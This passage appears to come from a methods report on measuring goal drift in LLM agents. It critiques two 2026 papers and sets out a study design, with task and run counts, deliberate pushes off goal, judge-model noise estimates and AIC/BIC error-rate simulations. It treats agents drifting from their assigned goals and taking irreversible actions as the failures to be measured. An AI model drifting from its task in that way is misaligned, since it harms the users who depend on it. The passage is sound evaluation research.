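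*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) restates the drift equation as a definition. Its new experiments instead test whether two agents built on the same model fail together. In 18,000 two-agent tasks, both agents failed in 90 per cent of the cases where at least one did. The paper also proves that if a fitted model has the wrong form, a confidence bound based on it can become less reliable as data accumulate. This result applies equally to the paper's own drift equation. The random error shrinks while the error from the wrong model stays the same, so the bound closes in on the wrong value, as happened with the biologists' noisy datasets.

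Bhardwaj's first paper credits *Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) with showing that drift is real and measurable. In Rath's 847 simulated workflows, a stability index built from 12 measures of behaviour fell by 0.08 points per 50 interactions at first and by 0.19 between interactions 300 and 400. Rath suggests that drift reinforces itself, which in this report's terms would mean a persistence above 1.

A simulation can only produce the dynamics its author built into it, deliberately or not. The acceleration is therefore a property of Rath's program, not evidence of how deployed agents drift. Some passages obscure this, such as a limitation that refers to "observation windows" of up to 18 months.

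### A study with 1,000 runs

A study that could separate the models might use 40 tasks with 25 runs each. Every run would last at least 50 steps, with a step defined the same way throughout, such as one tool call. The tasks should be open-ended, like managing a portfolio, so that no run finishes early. A pilot should confirm that the scores change at all.

How many tasks to sample and how many times to run each depends on what the study should estimate. If 30 per cent of all tasks produce absorbing drift, a sample of 40 tasks estimates that share with a standard error of 7 percentage points, even if the analyst classifies every task correctly. Ten tasks with 100 runs each would use the same total number of runs and double the standard error. With 200 tasks and five runs each, the sampling error would be 3 points, but five runs are often too few to classify a task.

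For each task, the researchers could write five scripts of user messages and run each script five times. They would leave three of those runs alone, push the agent off its goal at a preset step in the fourth, and send a reminder at a random step in the fifth. They can include all 25 runs in the same likelihood, because the log records the timing of each push and reminder and the term $\beta x_{ijt}$ accounts for them. The log should also record every automatic summary of the agent's context and every irreversible action, since the damage from such an action remains even if the agent returns to its goal.

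In this design, runs continue after the first failure for at least as long as the agent would need to recover. If agents enter a bad state with a hazard of 2 per cent per step, the 25 runs of a task would spend a total of about 470 steps in that state when each run lasts 50 steps. If agents return at a rate of 0.2 per cent per step, about 40 per cent of such tasks would show no return and look absorbing. Extending the runs to 100 steps triples the time in the bad state and lowers that figure to about 6 per cent.

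Researchers could estimate the noise by having a judge model score a random tenth of the steps three times. With 5,000 rescored steps, they would know the variance of the judging error to within 1 or 2 per cent. They can also measure chance variation in the agent's choice of action by saving its context at a few steps, generating the next action 20 times from each, and scoring the results. The spread of those scores combines noise with real shocks, and researchers can tell how much of it carries over only from the later steps of a run.

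### Simulating the error rates

Before collecting the data, the researchers should find out how often their procedure would give the right answer. They fit each candidate model to pilot logs, then use each fitted model to generate 1,000 artificial studies with the planned numbers of tasks, runs and steps, and the same noise and score limits. They fit every candidate to every artificial study, apply their planned selection rule, and count how often it picks the model that generated the data. With 1,000 studies, an estimated error rate of 5 per cent has a standard error of 0.7 percentage points. Cooper and colleagues recommend simulating the random walk to get the correct threshold for the test, and the favoured alternative to check whether the fit recovers known values.

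The table gives approximate chances of choosing the right model in the simplest case, a choice between a random walk and mean reversion for a single task. The calculation assumes 50-step runs that all start at the typical level, and counts each score as one observation for BIC. It uses a large-sample formula, so the figures for five runs are rough.

| True process | AIC, 5 runs | AIC, 25 runs | BIC, 5 runs | BIC, 25 runs |
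|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 92% | 92% | 99% | >99% |
| Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.95$ | 80% | >99% | 46% | 99% |
| Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.98$ | 41% | 89% | 12% | 50% |
| Mean reversion, $\varphi = 0.99$ | 23% | 54% | 5% | 12% |
| Random walk with noise, fitted without it | 26% | <1% | 80% | 1% |

Twenty-five runs are enough to detect mean reversion with a half-life of 13.5 steps ($\varphi = 0.95$), but not with a half-life of 69 steps ($\varphi = 0.99$), which is longer than the run. The last row shows the same problem the biologists encountered. BIC usually avoids the mistake with five runs but almost always makes it with 25. Adding the noise term should return the error rates to near those in the first row.

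AIC's 8 per cent error rate in the first row also matters when researchers count tasks. If drift were a random walk on all 40 tasks, AIC would still label about three of them mean-reverting. A report that agents correct themselves on three of the 40 tasks would then reflect only AIC's errors. A hierarchical model handles this better than classifying each task separately, because it estimates how persistence varies across tasks and pulls the least certain estimates towards the average.

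The full simulation would include the absorbing state, task effects and scripts. It should also include processes outside the candidate models, such as a random walk reset by occasional reminders or an agent without memory that follows a slowly changing user. If the procedure labels either process mean-reverting with high confidence, the researchers will know before the study starts that this result can have more than one explanation.

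Once the real data are in, the same program can check whether the selected model fits them adequately, because the best of the three may still fit poorly. The researchers generate artificial logs from that model and compare them with the real ones on features they didn't fit directly, such as the variance between runs at each step, the variance ratio at long lags and the distribution of recovery times. An Ornstein-Uhlenbeck model of GPT-5.2's 12-turn conversations would have produced average curves that rise early and then flatten, and plotting ten of them beside the real curve would probably have been enough to raise doubts about the model.
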